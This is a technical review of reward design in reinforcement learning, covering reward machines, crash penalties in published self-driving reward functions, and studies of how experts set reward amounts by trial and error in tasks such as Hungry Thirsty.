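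Abel and colleagues also provide efficient algorithms that take a task and an environment and either return a suitable reward function or report that none exists. To choose reward amounts this way, the designer needs a complete model of the environment and must be able to say which policies are acceptable. The amounts are only guaranteed to express the task. Abel and colleagues leave how quickly an agent learns from them to later work.

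### Why the machine doesn't settle the amounts

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* describes a reward machine as a representation of reward structure, and treats shaping as only one of its uses. The coffee machine has a single non-zero amount, so there are no ratios to choose. This changes as soon as the designer adds a reward x for picking up coffee. The structure does prevent the endless loop of the door-key task, since the machine can leave u₀ only once per episode. But x can still change the best policy. Suppose that one coffee station is 4 steps from the start and 14 from the office, while another is 8 steps from the start and 4 from the office. With γ = 0.9, the returns are:

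- nearer station: 0.729x + 0.167
- farther station: 0.478x + 0.314

If x is 0, the farther station is better because the whole trip takes 12 steps instead of 18. Once x is more than about 0.59, the nearer station is better, so the robot delivers the coffee later than it could. Kwon and colleagues found that their method usually did better than those of Toro Icarte and colleagues, but not in a version of the office where the robot's movements were unreliable. They suspect that their agent similarly fetched coffee from a closer location and then had a longer route to the remaining sub-goals.

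Kwon and colleagues also show what can go wrong when a formula determines the amounts. Their robot must collect an orange and a blue flag in either order, avoid a yellow one, and finish within 25 steps. They estimate how far each machine state is from success by how many combinations of events lead onwards, which gives a reward of 1 for each flag. The best route reaches the orange flag in 16 steps and the blue one 4 steps later. Another route reaches the blue flag in 10 steps but leaves too little time for the orange one. With γ = 0.9:

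- one flag: 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39
- both flags: 0.9¹⁵ + 0.9¹⁹ ≈ 0.34

So the robot gets a higher return by abandoning the task halfway. Adding a penalty for each step without progress makes this worse, because the robot then gets the highest return by going straight to the forbidden yellow flag, which ends the episode early. The return is −0.69 for that route, −1.15 for one flag and −1.33 for both.

The same problem can arise with amounts chosen by hand. One method in *RLAF* (2025) takes the machine as given and assigns +1 for each completed sub-goal and −0.1 for every other step. With these amounts, delivering the coffee in two stages of 15 steps each would return 2 − 28 × 0.1 = −0.8 without discounting. Breaking a decoration on the third step would return more, −0.3.

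Kwon and colleagues solve this by changing the reward amounts during training. After every N episodes, they check how often the agent completes the task. If the rate is too low, they raise the reward for getting past the stage where the agent is stuck. In the example, one update raises the reward for the second flag from 1 to 101, and the best route now returns 13.85, compared with 0.39. They prove that after enough updates, at least one policy with the highest return also gets as far through the task as any policy can. The designer still has to choose N, the success threshold and the size of the increase, and the best settings can depend on the task.

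The designer also has to choose whether to reward partial success. Kwon and colleagues blocked the office so that the robot could never deliver the coffee. Every policy then gets no reward under the original machine, and potential-based shaping can't make fetching the coffee better than standing still. A designer who still wants the robot to fetch the coffee must add a separate reward for doing so.

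### Rare and unequal transitions

Zhou and Li use a reward machine with three states to make two arguments about reward amounts. A is the start, B is completion and C is some other event. The agent can go from A to B directly or through C.

The first argument is that a sparse reward, given only for reaching B, provides almost no guidance if the agent very rarely reaches B while exploring. Suppose an untrained agent completes the task in one episode out of 10,000. The chance that it sees no reward in its first 1,000 episodes is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%. The machine may record that the agent has reached C many times, but this doesn't help if reaching C earns no reward. Counterfactual experience can help only if the agent sometimes makes the final move, even in the wrong machine state, as when the robot enters the office without coffee.

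Their second argument is that shaping computed from the machine ignores how difficult each transition is in the environment. Suppose an agent heading directly for B succeeds with probability 0.01. An agent heading for C gets there in half of its episodes but completes the task from C only once in 1,000 attempts, so it succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.001 = 0.0005. If reaching C earns a noticeable reward, an agent may spend many episodes perfecting the worse route.

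The automated method described above wouldn't favour C in this machine. A and C are both one transition from B, so both have a potential of −1, and every step that doesn't complete the task earns 0.1, whether or not it leads to C. But the method doesn't account for the difference in difficulty, since it treats the two states as equally close to the goal.

Now suppose the designer gives C a potential of 0.5 and the other states 0. One can reply to Zhou and Li that potential-based bonuses never change the best policy. Ignoring discounting, the agent gains 0.5 when it reaches C and loses 0.5 when the episode ends, whether or not it completes the task. So the average return is still 0.0005 if the agent goes through C and 0.01 if it goes directly.

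This reply is correct, but it concerns only the best policy. The gain comes as soon as the agent reaches C, while the loss may come hundreds of steps later. Until the agent has learned that being in C is worth about −0.5 from then on, it will keep going there. This slows learning, which is what Zhou and Li's argument is about. With limited training, slower learning can also mean a worse final policy. With an ordinary bonus, the agent would keep the 0.5, so heading for C would return about 0.25 and be the best policy.

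### Machines from planners and from experience

A reward machine's structure can also be wrong. If the machine requires an unnecessary order or method, its best policy may not be the best policy for the task, as Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues (2024) point out in *Maximally Permissive Reward Machines*. In one of their examples, an agent can build a bridge from wood and iron or from wood and grass. A machine based on one plan makes the agent use that plan's materials even if the others are closer. Varricchione and colleagues use a planning algorithm to find all the plans and combine them into one machine. They prove that this machine's best policies get at least as much reward as those of a machine built from any single plan.

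Other researchers learn the machine while the agent explores. This is harder in practice because the labelling function may make mistakes. If the robot is at a coffee station 1% of the time and its coffee detector is right 99% of the time, only half of its coffee detections are correct, because the robot is usually elsewhere. In *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* by Parać, Nodari and colleagues (2024), the agent tracks the probability of being in each machine state and learns a new machine when the current one fails to explain a run. In the office and similar grid worlds, these agents performed about as well as agents with handmade machines. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) continues this work.

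The rewards can also be noisy. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (Corazza, Gavran and Neider, 2025) presents a method for learning the smallest machine that accounts for the rewards an agent has received, allowing for random variation in each. The method guarantees that the agent converges to an optimal policy in the limit.

These methods all need a reward to learn from. Parać and colleagues give a reward of 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise, and Corazza and colleagues estimate the reward amounts that the environment already gives. The methods can recover the stages of a task, but someone must already have decided how much to reward success. Toro Icarte and colleagues suggest that a user could instead draw the machine and learn its rewards from demonstrations. Zhou and Li (2022) later did something close to this in *A Hierarchical Bayesian Approach to Inverse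 Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machine*.

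## Published driving rewards: what a crash penalty implies

The coffee machine example needed only one reward amount, but reward functions for self-driving cars usually have several, and most of them apply at every step. The agent earns or loses a little each tenth of a second for its speed, lane position and steering, and it pays a penalty if it crashes. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers that trained driving agents with reinforcement learning in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*. They studied 10 closely and wrote to the papers' authors for missing details, because only one of the 10 fully described its reward function, discount factor, step length and rules for ending an episode. Nine gave enough information to calculate the return of a particular drive. In the tenth, collisions seem to be impossible.

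The review proposes eight sanity checks for reward functions. Two of them need only arithmetic, so a designer can run them before training anything.

### Crashing halfway or staying parked

In the preference test, a designer picks two trajectories, A and B, that people can easily rank. If people consider A worse, the returns should satisfy G(A) < G(B). For driving, Knox and colleagues compare a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway with a car that stays parked. They presume that any reasonable group of stakeholders would prefer the parked car to a certain crash. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash the higher return. One of the seven was for a racing video game, where real safety standards don't apply, so a fairer count is six out of eight.

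One of these reward functions comes from *End-to-End Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Implicit Affordances*, by Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2020), who trained a car in the simulator CARLA. In plain words, it is:

```
every 0.1 seconds, add up:
  speed      ->  1 − |desired speed − actual speed| / 40
  position   ->  between −0.5 and 0, for distance from the ideal path
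  heading    ->  between −0.5 and 0, for pointing the wrong way
when the episode ends in a failure, such as a collision  ->  −1
```

Knox and colleagues assume a 1 km trip at 30 km/h, which takes 120 seconds or 1,200 steps, and perfect driving up to any crash. They also assume that the simulator removes a stationary car after 10 seconds. The returns are:

- successful trip: 1,200 × 1 = 1,200
- crash halfway: 600 × 1 − 1 = 599
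- staying parked: 100 × (1 − 30/40) = 25

With a collision penalty of c, driving and then crashing returns 600 − c, so parking is better only if c is more than 575. The actual penalty is 1. The assumed length of the trip hardly matters, because a car that drives perfectly for 2.7 seconds and then crashes returns 26, more than the 25 for parking.

These figures leave out discounting, which Knox and colleagues regard as an aid to learning rather than part of the task. Including it would make the problem worse. Toromanoff and colleagues trained with a discount factor of 0.99, so at the start of the trip a penalty 600 steps away counts for about 0.24% of its size. The penalty would have to be about 35,000 for parking to have the higher return.

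### How many crashes are acceptable

Passing the preference test is a low bar, since it compares parking with a certain crash. A real car has some small chance of crashing on each trip. The indifference-point test finds the success rate p at which driving and parking are equally good:

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

so

p = (G(parked) − G(crash)) / (G(success) − G(crash))

Like the best policy, p depends only on the ratios between the amounts.

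Two of the nine reward functions passed the preference test. One was for crossing intersections, with returns of 0.8 for success, −10.1 for a crash and −1 for staying put. This gives p = 9.1/10.9 ≈ 0.835, so driving is better than parking as long as fewer than about one trip in six ends in a crash. To compare tasks, Knox and colleagues convert p into a distance:

km per collision = (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × length of a trip

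The 0.5 is the half trip that ends in the crash. For the intersection, where a trip is about 20 metres, the result is 0.11 km per collision. The other reward function, from a system called LeTS-Drive, gives 1.02 km. (The appendix prints a crash return of −515.71 for LeTS-Drive, which leaves out the part of the penalty that depends on speed. The printed value of p fits the correct return, about −2,342.)

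Knox and colleagues compare these distances with rough estimates for American drivers. They estimate that a drunk 16–17-year-old drives roughly 2,000 km per collision, about 2,000 times the LeTS-Drive figure. Under all nine reward functions, a car can crash more often than this teenager and still get a higher return by driving than by staying parked. The human estimates count only crashes reported to the police, which probably makes people look somewhat safer than they are, but this could hardly explain a factor of 2,000.

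The same test shows what penalty the reward of Toromanoff and colleagues would need. If a fraction q of trips ends in a crash halfway, driving and parking are equally good when

1200(1 − q) + (600 − c)q = 25, or c = 1175/q − 600

| Trips that end in a crash | Penalty at which driving and parking are equal |
|---|---|
| all | 575 |
| 1 in 2 | 1,750 |
| 1 in 10 | 11,150 |
| 1 in 100 | 116,900 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,174,400 |
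| 1 in 10,000 | 11,749,400 |

If the car should stay parked whenever more than one trip in 10,000 would end in a crash, the penalty has to be about 11.7 million. That standard is still lenient. It allows a crash every 10,000 km, while a sober 16–17-year-old drives about 75,000 km per crash, based on the review's assumption that drinking multiplies the risk by 37.

### Why nobody notices

Larger crash penalties are no easier to judge at a glance than a penalty of 1, which may look too small. Three reward functions in the review's appendix penalize a collision by exactly 10, and only one of them passes the preference test. The last column below is derived from the returns in the appendix.

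| Task | Collision penalty | Penalty needed for parking to match a crash halfway |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing an intersection | 10 | 0.9 |
| Driving through a roundabout | 10 | 661.5 |
| Highway driving | 10 | 683.9 |
| City driving with a motion planner | 50 | 3,936 |
| City driving with turn commands | 100 | 17,000 |

At the intersection, the car earns 1 for reaching the other side and loses 0.01 per step, so it has little to gain before it gets across. In the roundabout, it earns 4.9 per step of a tenth of a second, so three steps of driving earn more than a crash takes away. In the last row, the agent earns its speed in km/h at every step. At 60 km/h, it makes up the crash penalty of 100 in a fifth of a second.

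To judge a collision penalty, a designer has to know the car's speed, the length of the trip, the number of steps per second and the reward for staying parked. If Toromanoff and colleagues had used 20 steps per second and kept the same reward amounts, a successful trip would have returned 2,400 and the collision penalty would have mattered half as much. In the fourth row, most of the difficulty comes from the parked car, which loses about 6,000 over six minutes for not driving at the target speed.

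A car trained with a reward that fails the preference test can still learn to avoid crashes. Under the reward of Toromanoff and colleagues, a car that crashes halfway through a trip receives 601 less than one that completes it, and 600 of this is the reward it would have received in the second half. A car that is already moving therefore has good reason to avoid a crash. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) reports that its agents learned safe policies even with a collision penalty of zero, as long as they received no reward after a collision.

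But lost reward is not always enough to deter an agent from crashing. *BXRL* (2026) describes an agent that learned to drive on a simulated highway. It first learned to slow down and keep right, and its survival rate rose from 0.04 to 0.85. It then learned to speed up, and in six test situations it became more likely to choose actions that led to a crash. *BXRL* attributes this to the extra speed earning more reward than the crashes lost. The situations were hand-picked, so they don't show how often the agent crashed overall.

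### Penalties that keep the car parked

Designers have a reason to keep collision penalties small. An untrained car crashes on most trips. If it crashes on even half of them, any penalty above 1,750 in the example makes parking the better choice. With a penalty of 11.7 million, the agent would correctly learn that parking is better than driving at its current skill level, and it might stay parked permanently, like the door-key agent that learns to avoid the door.

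*DriveMind* (2025) trained agents with a reward of −1 for a collision and 0 for everything else, and those trained with PPO ended up at almost zero speed. This is an extreme case, since no policy can score higher than staying parked under that reward. A more detailed reward with a heavy collision penalty led to comfortable but often overly cautious driving. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) recommends ensuring that agents get enough positive rewards early in training to balance the penalties.

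Knox and colleagues accept that an agent can get stuck in this way, but argue that a lenient penalty is the wrong solution. Whether a penalty deters crashes without deterring driving depends on how well the agent currently drives, but the reward function should define the task regardless of the agent's skill. They suggest either starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well or raising the penalty in stages. In the staged approach, the designer sets the final penalty according to the risk that people would accept, starts training with a much smaller one, and increases it as the agent improves. Because training ends with the final penalty, the best policy at that point is the best policy for the real task.

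Going by the table of penalties for the 1 km trip, the penalty could be 1,000 while the car crashes on half its trips, and driving would still be better than parking. It could rise to 100,000 once the car crashes on one trip in 100. The last stages would be difficult, however. A car that crashes once in 10,000 trips drives about 12 million steps between crashes, so a training run of 300 million steps would include only about 25 crashes. Each would bring an enormous penalty, and very large rewards can also disrupt learning.

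Several recent systems raise penalties during training, though not necessarily to a level based on acceptable risk:

- *MILER* (2026) increases the penalties for collisions, unsafe speeds and jerky driving over the first 2% of training, specifically so that the car doesn't learn to stand still.
- *Heterogeneous Self-Play for Realistic Highway Traffic Simulation* (2026) increases the penalties for collisions and for leaving the road, while reducing the reward for progress to zero.
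- Saleem and Kim (2026), in *CORAL*, change the weights of five reward components over five stages, as the routes get longer and the rules stricter.

Saleem and Kim also tested what the schedules contribute. With both the changing weights and the staged routes, the car reached its goal in all 20 test episodes at the hardest stage. Removing both cut its success rate to 55%, and removing only one also lowered it. This supports staged training in general, but the weights cover much more than collisions, and 20 episodes are far too few to detect a crash rate of one in 100.

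### Shaping terms and tuning by hand

Most of the 1,200 points for a successful trip come from matching a desired speed. Rewarding speed is advice about how to drive, whereas reaching the destination is an outcome. Knox and colleagues call such advice reward shaping and are confident that 13 of the 19 papers used it, while two more are arguable. The papers rewarded cars for staying in the centre of the lane, overtaking or steering straight, and penalized them for changing lanes. Such advice can be bad, as when a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

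Eight of the 13 were among the 10 papers that the review studied closely. None of the eight separated the shaping terms from the reward for the actual task, and none discussed whether the shaping could change the best policy. Potential-based bonuses are guaranteed not to change it. So if a trained car often crashes, a reader can't easily tell whether the agent learned badly or did what the reward function encouraged. Only three of the eight reported the returns of their trained agents.

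*A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) still lists many such terms, including a small bonus for every step without a collision, which a parked car can also receive.

The authors of eight papers told Knox and colleagues how they had chosen their amounts. All eight had used trial and error, adjusting the weights or terms until the agent drove satisfactorily. Knox and colleagues give several reasons to distrust this:

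- The amounts may suit only the algorithm, training time and situations that the designer happened to test.
- Comparisons between algorithms favour the one that the designer used while tuning.
- Designers probably train the final agent for longer than the agents they used for tuning, so the amounts may no longer suit it.

They did not test the consequences experimentally, and controlled evidence came later. They also found no catastrophic loopholes in the driving papers, and suggest this may be because rewards are designed by trial and error. A designer would notice a car driving in circles and correct the reward. A designer who only watches trained cars drive would not have a similar chance to notice that a drive certain to end in a crash has a higher return than parking.

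Tuning reward weights is still laborious. *SceneFactory* (2026), a driving simulator whose reward has ten terms, reports that choosing the weights "required extensive iteration". Sisask et al. (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, instead draw the collision penalty's coefficient at random between 0 and 1 for each simulated driver and give the policy that value, which produces a mixture of careful and reckless drivers. Getting one good driver from such a policy still requires choosing a coefficient.

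### A simpler reward, and a reward in money

Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, cite the review and replace the long sum of terms with a reward for progress. According to them, the design of Toromanoff and colleagues had become the dominant one for leading reinforcement-learning systems in CARLA. Their own reward at each step is:

(percentage of the route completed in this step) × (factors between 0 and 1 for minor violations, such as speeding) − T

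A collision ends the episode, with T = 1. The two tests are easy to apply:

- successful trip: 100
- crash halfway: 50 − 1 = 49
- staying parked: 0

So this reward also fails the preference test. T would have to be more than 50 to pass it, and about a million to keep the car parked when more than one trip in 10,000 ends in a crash. Jaeger and colleagues keep T small so that, early in training, the agent isn't worse off for starting to drive. *MILER* builds on their training code and adds the gradual increase in penalties.

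The simpler reward nevertheless produced better drivers when training used large batches. Jaeger and colleagues compared it with the reward from Roach, an earlier system similar in design to that of Toromanoff and colleagues. When each update used a small batch of experience, the Roach reward gave a driving score of 34 and the new one 21. With batches four times as large, the Roach reward's score fell to 2 and the new one's rose to 38. On many routes the agents trained with the Roach reward didn't drive at all, because they could score well on position and heading by standing still. A car can therefore learn to stay parked for reasons largely unrelated to the collision penalty. After much longer training, the new system also hit other vehicles far less often than Roach did (a rate of 0.36 against 2.42).

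This result shows that a reward function can fail the preference test and still produce a relatively safe driver, because the test concerns the decision to set off at all. The CARLA benchmark doesn't measure that decision. Its driving score multiplies the completed share of the route by a factor that falls with each violation, so a car that crashes halfway scores more than a parked car, which scores zero. Failing the test would matter when the right choice is to stay at home, for example in thick fog.

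*Beyond Policy Support* (2026) changes the structure of the penalty instead of its amount. It divides driving into 3.2-second chunks, and a serious failure sets the return of the whole chunk to −5. Progress within that chunk therefore can't make up for a crash, but progress over a whole trip still can, because the car keeps what it earned in earlier chunks.

Knox and colleagues also suggest choosing the amounts by expressing everything in money. The reward would be the change in expected profit across everyone affected, including the value of lives. Governments already assign monetary values to lives, and the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. *Tactical Decision Making for Autonomous Trucks by Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses a reward in euros for a 2.2 km highway trip. Energy costs 0.925 euros and the driver costs 1.39 euros. Revenue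 is 20% above the total cost, which leaves a profit of about 0.46 euros.

A follow-up, *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles* (2026), sets the cost of a collision at the owner's own-risk payment, the part of an insurance claim that the owner pays. If this is 1,000 euros, driving is profitable only when crashes are rarer than about one in 2,200 trips, or 4,800 km. That limit is much stricter than the one implied by any of the nine reward functions in the review, but the payment covers only the owner's loss. If one crash in 1,000 killed someone, the American value of a life would add $11,600 to the average cost of a crash, more than ten times the owner's share.

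## Experts setting reward amounts by hand

The driving researchers who described their tuning had all used trial and error, and the practice is widespread. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 practitioners and found that 92% had used it for their most recent reward function. They then studied its consequences in a task small enough to compute the best policy for any reward function.

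### Four amounts in a small survival task

The task, Hungry Thirsty, takes place on a grid with a few walls. Food is in one corner and water in another, and each episode lasts 200 steps. The agent can move, eat or drink, and its goal is to avoid being hungry for as many steps as possible. It is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, and it can eat only at the food and only when it isn't thirsty. On each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and it stays thirsty until it drinks at the water.

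The designer sets four amounts:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | a | b |
| Fed | c | d |

A reward function is then a list [a, b, c, d]. The sparse version, [0, 0, 1, 1], rewards exactly what the designer wants. A positive b rewards a sub-goal, since the agent has to drink before it can eat. All designers use the same structure, so their reward functions can differ only in the amounts.

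### Rewards that suit one algorithm

Booth and colleagues gave each amount one of nine values between −1 and 1. After removing combinations that plainly reward staying at the water, they had 5,196 reward functions. They trained Q-learning agents on each one and counted how many of the 400,000 steps in all 2,000 training episodes the agents spent fed, averaging 10 runs per setting. The count therefore depends on both how quickly the agents learn and how well they behave by the end.

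Some reward functions worked well in one setting and badly in another. With the reward function [−1, −1, −1, 0.1], agents were fed during roughly 87,000 to 102,000 steps when the discount factor was 0.8, but only 5,000 to 20,000 when it was 0.99. These ranges are 90% bounds on the average, from 1,000 further runs.

To see how common this was, the researchers ranked all the reward functions in each setting and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau. Ignoring ties, tau is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau was 0.07 between discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8, so the two rankings put about 53.5% of pairs in the same order, compared with 50% expected by chance. Tau was 0.11 between two learning rates.

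The choice of algorithm mattered too. For 107 reward functions written by people, tau between pairs of algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. The reward function [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1] averaged 232,055 fed steps out of a possible million with DDQN, but 107 with A2C, another standard algorithm. A researcher who tuned this reward with DDQN might conclude that A2C can't learn the task.

Booth and colleagues call this overfitting, by analogy with a model that fits its training data too closely. The near-zero correlations probably overstate it, because averages over 10 runs are noisy. When they repeated the DDQN and A2C comparison with 30 runs each, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000, a gap that is still large but much smaller than before. Changing the discount factor can also change which policy is best, so a reward function may describe a different task at 0.8 than at 0.99. That can't explain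 the result for learning rates, which don't affect which policy is best.

Dierkes, Hoos and colleagues (2024) found similar evidence outside grid worlds. In *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape*, they trained agents to land a simulated spacecraft, trying 100 values of a reward weight with 100 values of an algorithm setting. How well a weight worked depended on the setting, more strongly for some pairs of weight and setting than for others.

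### What thirty practitioners submitted

Booth and colleagues also watched 30 people design rewards for Hungry Thirsty. The participants came from four American research universities and had studied or used reinforcement learning, and 17 of them were PhD students. Each had an hour to choose the four reward amounts, an algorithm and its settings, and had to train at least three agents while thinking aloud. Everyone received $40, with a $10 bonus for the ten best agents. The first 12 participants struggled on a 6×6 grid, so the other 18 used a 4×4 one.

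The researchers computed the best policy for each submitted reward function and checked whether an agent following it ate as often as one following the best policy for the sparse reward. When the food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% of the submissions passed. Only 47% also passed when they were in opposite corners, so 53% of these experts had specified the wrong task for at least one layout.

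Of the 22 participants who had tried several reward functions and whose submission worked in the easier layouts, 15 (68%) had overfitted. One of them, P20, tried [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1], which gave 138,092 fed steps with DDQN, but submitted [−5, 15, 5, 100], which gave 1,031. Most of the submitted amounts were 50 to 150 times the earlier ones, so the scale of the rewards may partly explain the worse result.

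The 68% depends on a fairly loose test. A participant counted as overfitting if, with any one of three standard algorithms, any reward function they had tried beat their final choice by 20,000 fed steps over 5,000 episodes, or four steps per episode. Participants tried 4.1 reward functions on average, so there were about nine chances to find such a gap. The participant's own choice of algorithm was not part of the test. The 53% is firmer because it doesn't depend on how any agent learned.

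Almost all the participants (97%) added rewards for sub-goals or penalties for hunger, although every available algorithm could learn from the sparse reward.

### Judging each state on its own

Most of the experts (83%) chose amounts by asking how good each situation was. One participant, P25, reasoned that being fed and not thirsty was best and should earn 1, while being hungry and thirsty was worst and should earn −1. P25 also thought avoiding thirst mattered more than avoiding hunger, and so assigned 0.3 to being hungry but not thirsty and −0.35 to being thirsty but fed.

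But training maximises the total. Suppose the food is nine moves from the water, the longest distance on the 4×4 grid, and the agent has just drunk. If it reaches the food before becoming thirsty, a round trip earns on average:

- walking to the food, hungry: 9 × 0.3 = 2.7
- eating about 10 times, until it becomes thirsty: 9 × 1 − 0.35 = 8.65
- walking back, hungry and thirsty: 9 × (−1) = −9
- drinking: 0.3

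The trip earns a total of 2.65 over 29 steps. If the agent stays at the water and drinks for 29 steps, it earns 29 × 0.3 = 8.7. The trip usually earns less than 2.65, because the agent has only a 0.9⁹ ≈ 39% chance of reaching the food before it gets thirsty. So the best policy is to drink forever and never eat.

Knowing about the problem doesn't guarantee avoiding it. Another participant, P23, remarked that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would make the agent collect rewards at the water instead of looking for food. P23 nevertheless submitted [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1], which has exactly such a reward. With these amounts:

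| Distance to food | Successful round trip | Drinking for the same time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 moves | 11.35 | 8.5 |
| 9 moves | 14.05 | 14.5 |

P23's reward therefore works when the food is close and fails when it is far away, as Booth and colleagues found. This is hard to see from the four numbers without doing the sum, and only 30% of the experts mentioned rewards adding up.

Booth and colleagues suggest that reward machines might help people avoid such mistakes, but they did not test this. More structure would help in this case. If the agent received b only for a drink that ended its thirst, staying at the water would earn about a tenth as much reward, since thirst returns on about one step in ten. The designer would still have to notice that staying at the water was a problem.

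### Treating the written reward as evidence

One response is to stop taking the designer's numbers literally. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat a written reward as evidence about what the designer wanted in the environments they had in mind. They assume that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour there:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true value of the behaviour that the written reward produces in training)

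The number β expresses how skilled the designer is. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible true reward.

In one example, a designer gives a robot 1 for reaching a target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, but forgets to account for lava. The training map has no lava, so the robot would have behaved the same there whether lava was worth −10 or +10, and both values remain equally likely. Their average is zero, so a robot that maximised expected reward would still walk across lava. The researchers instead had the robot plan for the worst of the plausible rewards, and it avoided the lava. This worked even when the robot had no lava detector and received only raw measurements. It worked less well when the reward depended on a classifier that could mistake lava for the target.

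A robot that plans for the worst also avoids unfamiliar things that are good, such as a giant pot of gold in an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. They also assume a simple kind of error, whereas the errors in Hungry Thirsty were systematic. The method could help if P23 had been thinking of adjacent corners, because it would infer only that fetching nearby food is good. But if P25 had been thinking of food nine moves away, the method would treat endless drinking as evidence of what P25 wanted.

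*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) applies the same idea to several rewards at once. The designer writes a separate reward for each environment, and the method looks for a true reward that explains them all. Suppose each dirt tile carries a penalty of 1. On one map, a robot can avoid a grass tile by crossing three extra dirt tiles, and the designer gets it to do so by setting the grass penalty at 5. On another map, the detour is 10 extra dirt tiles, and the designer gets the robot to cross the grass by setting the penalty at 4. The two penalties differ, but any grass penalty between 3 and 10 would produce the intended behaviour on both maps.

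They tested this with 30 people on a set of five grid maps, and with 60 people who set four weights for a robot arm moving near a person and a vase. Each participant designed one reward for all the environments together and also a separate reward for each environment. Designing the rewards separately took 51.4% less time on average. It also reduced regret, the true reward lost compared with the best possible behaviour, by 69.8% in new environments. It had little advantage when every map contained all five types of terrain, since each map was then about as complicated as the whole problem.

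The researchers showed these participants, who were online workers, the route the robot should take. The participants only had to find weights that reproduced it, and a planner showed them the result. The study therefore provides little evidence about designers who are unsure what they want, or about overfitting to a learning algorithm.

The choice of environments also matters, as the two distances in Hungry Thirsty show. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021), the software chooses the next environment, picking one where the designer's answer should give the most information about the true reward. In a study with 14 robotics experts and a simplified driving task, the resulting rewards led to fewer violations, such as collisions, than when the software picked environments at random or by difficulty. Some of the most useful environments didn't look hard, such as a fairly empty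 road with two other cars, where the current reward led to a crash.

### Comparing a reward's ranking with a person's

A designer may find it easier to say which of two drives is better than to put a number on either. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, use such judgements to score a reward function without training an agent. Their trajectory alignment coefficient is a form of Kendall's tau:

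(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that are in the same order for the person and the returns, and Q is the number in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only in the returns, and Y is the number tied only for the person. The result ranges from −1 to 1.

Suppose a successful drive returns 10, a parked car 0 and a crash −50. A car that succeeds 90% of the time and otherwise crashes has an average return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, which is higher than the return for parking, but a person would probably rather park. The three outcomes and this risky drive form six pairs. The ranking by average return and the person's ranking disagree only on whether parking is better than the risky drive, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67.

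If all the trajectories start the same way, rescaling the rewards or adding potential-based bonuses doesn't change the coefficient. However, the coefficient gives every pair the same weight. In the driving example, the single disagreement is about whether a 10% chance of crashing is acceptable, which may matter more than the other five pairs combined. If the person had ranked 100 pairs, one such mistake would lower the coefficient only to 0.98.

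Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 practitioners to choose between pairs of reward functions for Hungry Thirsty. Participants chose the one that trained better agents 65% of the time without the coefficient, 93% with it, and 95% when they also saw a chart of the rankings. The researchers generated the "expert" ranking of 12 trajectories from the number of fed steps, which was also how they judged the trained agents, so the ranking was more consistent than a real expert's would be.

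Choosing between two finished reward functions is also easier than writing one. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) gave 11 practitioners the harder job of setting eight weights for the spacecraft-landing task. One of the researchers had compared 148 pairs of landings. All the practitioners could see each trajectory's return under their current weights, and six also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on the final weights landed on the pad 63% of the time in the group that saw the coefficient and 20% in the other group.

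This difference is statistically significant (p = 0.042), but it comes from very few people. The group without the coefficient had five members, and its average of 0.20 had a standard error of 0.20. One participant with a perfect reward function and four with useless ones would produce exactly these figures. Participants adjusted their weights 44 times on average with the coefficient and 50 times without it, so the work took many adjustments either way. Agents trained with the task's standard reward function landed on the pad every time.

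The same researchers also had software choose the weights by directly maximising a smooth version of the coefficient. With the weights it found from the 148 comparisons, the lander landed on the pad 70% of the time. In the racing game Gran Turismo 7, they kept the structure of the reward and learned only a few of the weights. When the comparisons favoured faster laps, the weight on progress rose from its default of 1 to 7, and the average lap time fell from 276.0 to 270.7 seconds. Comparisons that favoured aggressive driving gave a weight of 2.7 for overtaking and almost no penalty for collisions. For timid driving, the weight for overtaking was zero and the collision penalty was 2.4.

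### Tasks that tolerate rough amounts

Careful tuning isn't always necessary. Selder, Kristensson and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction*, trained over 500 policies to control a simulated arm with 26 muscles. In one task, the arm had to press whichever of four buttons matched a colour on a display. The reward had a bonus for pressing the correct button, a penalty for distance from it and an optional penalty for effort. Without the effort penalty, every bonus weight they tried from 0.5 to 100 gave a 100% success rate. Varying the distance weight from 0.1 to 10 made hardly any difference either.

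The reward's structure mattered much more. Policies trained without the bonus or without the distance penalty succeeded less than 25% of the time. Selder and colleagues conclude that designers don't need to find one specific set of weights, as long as they follow some basic principles.

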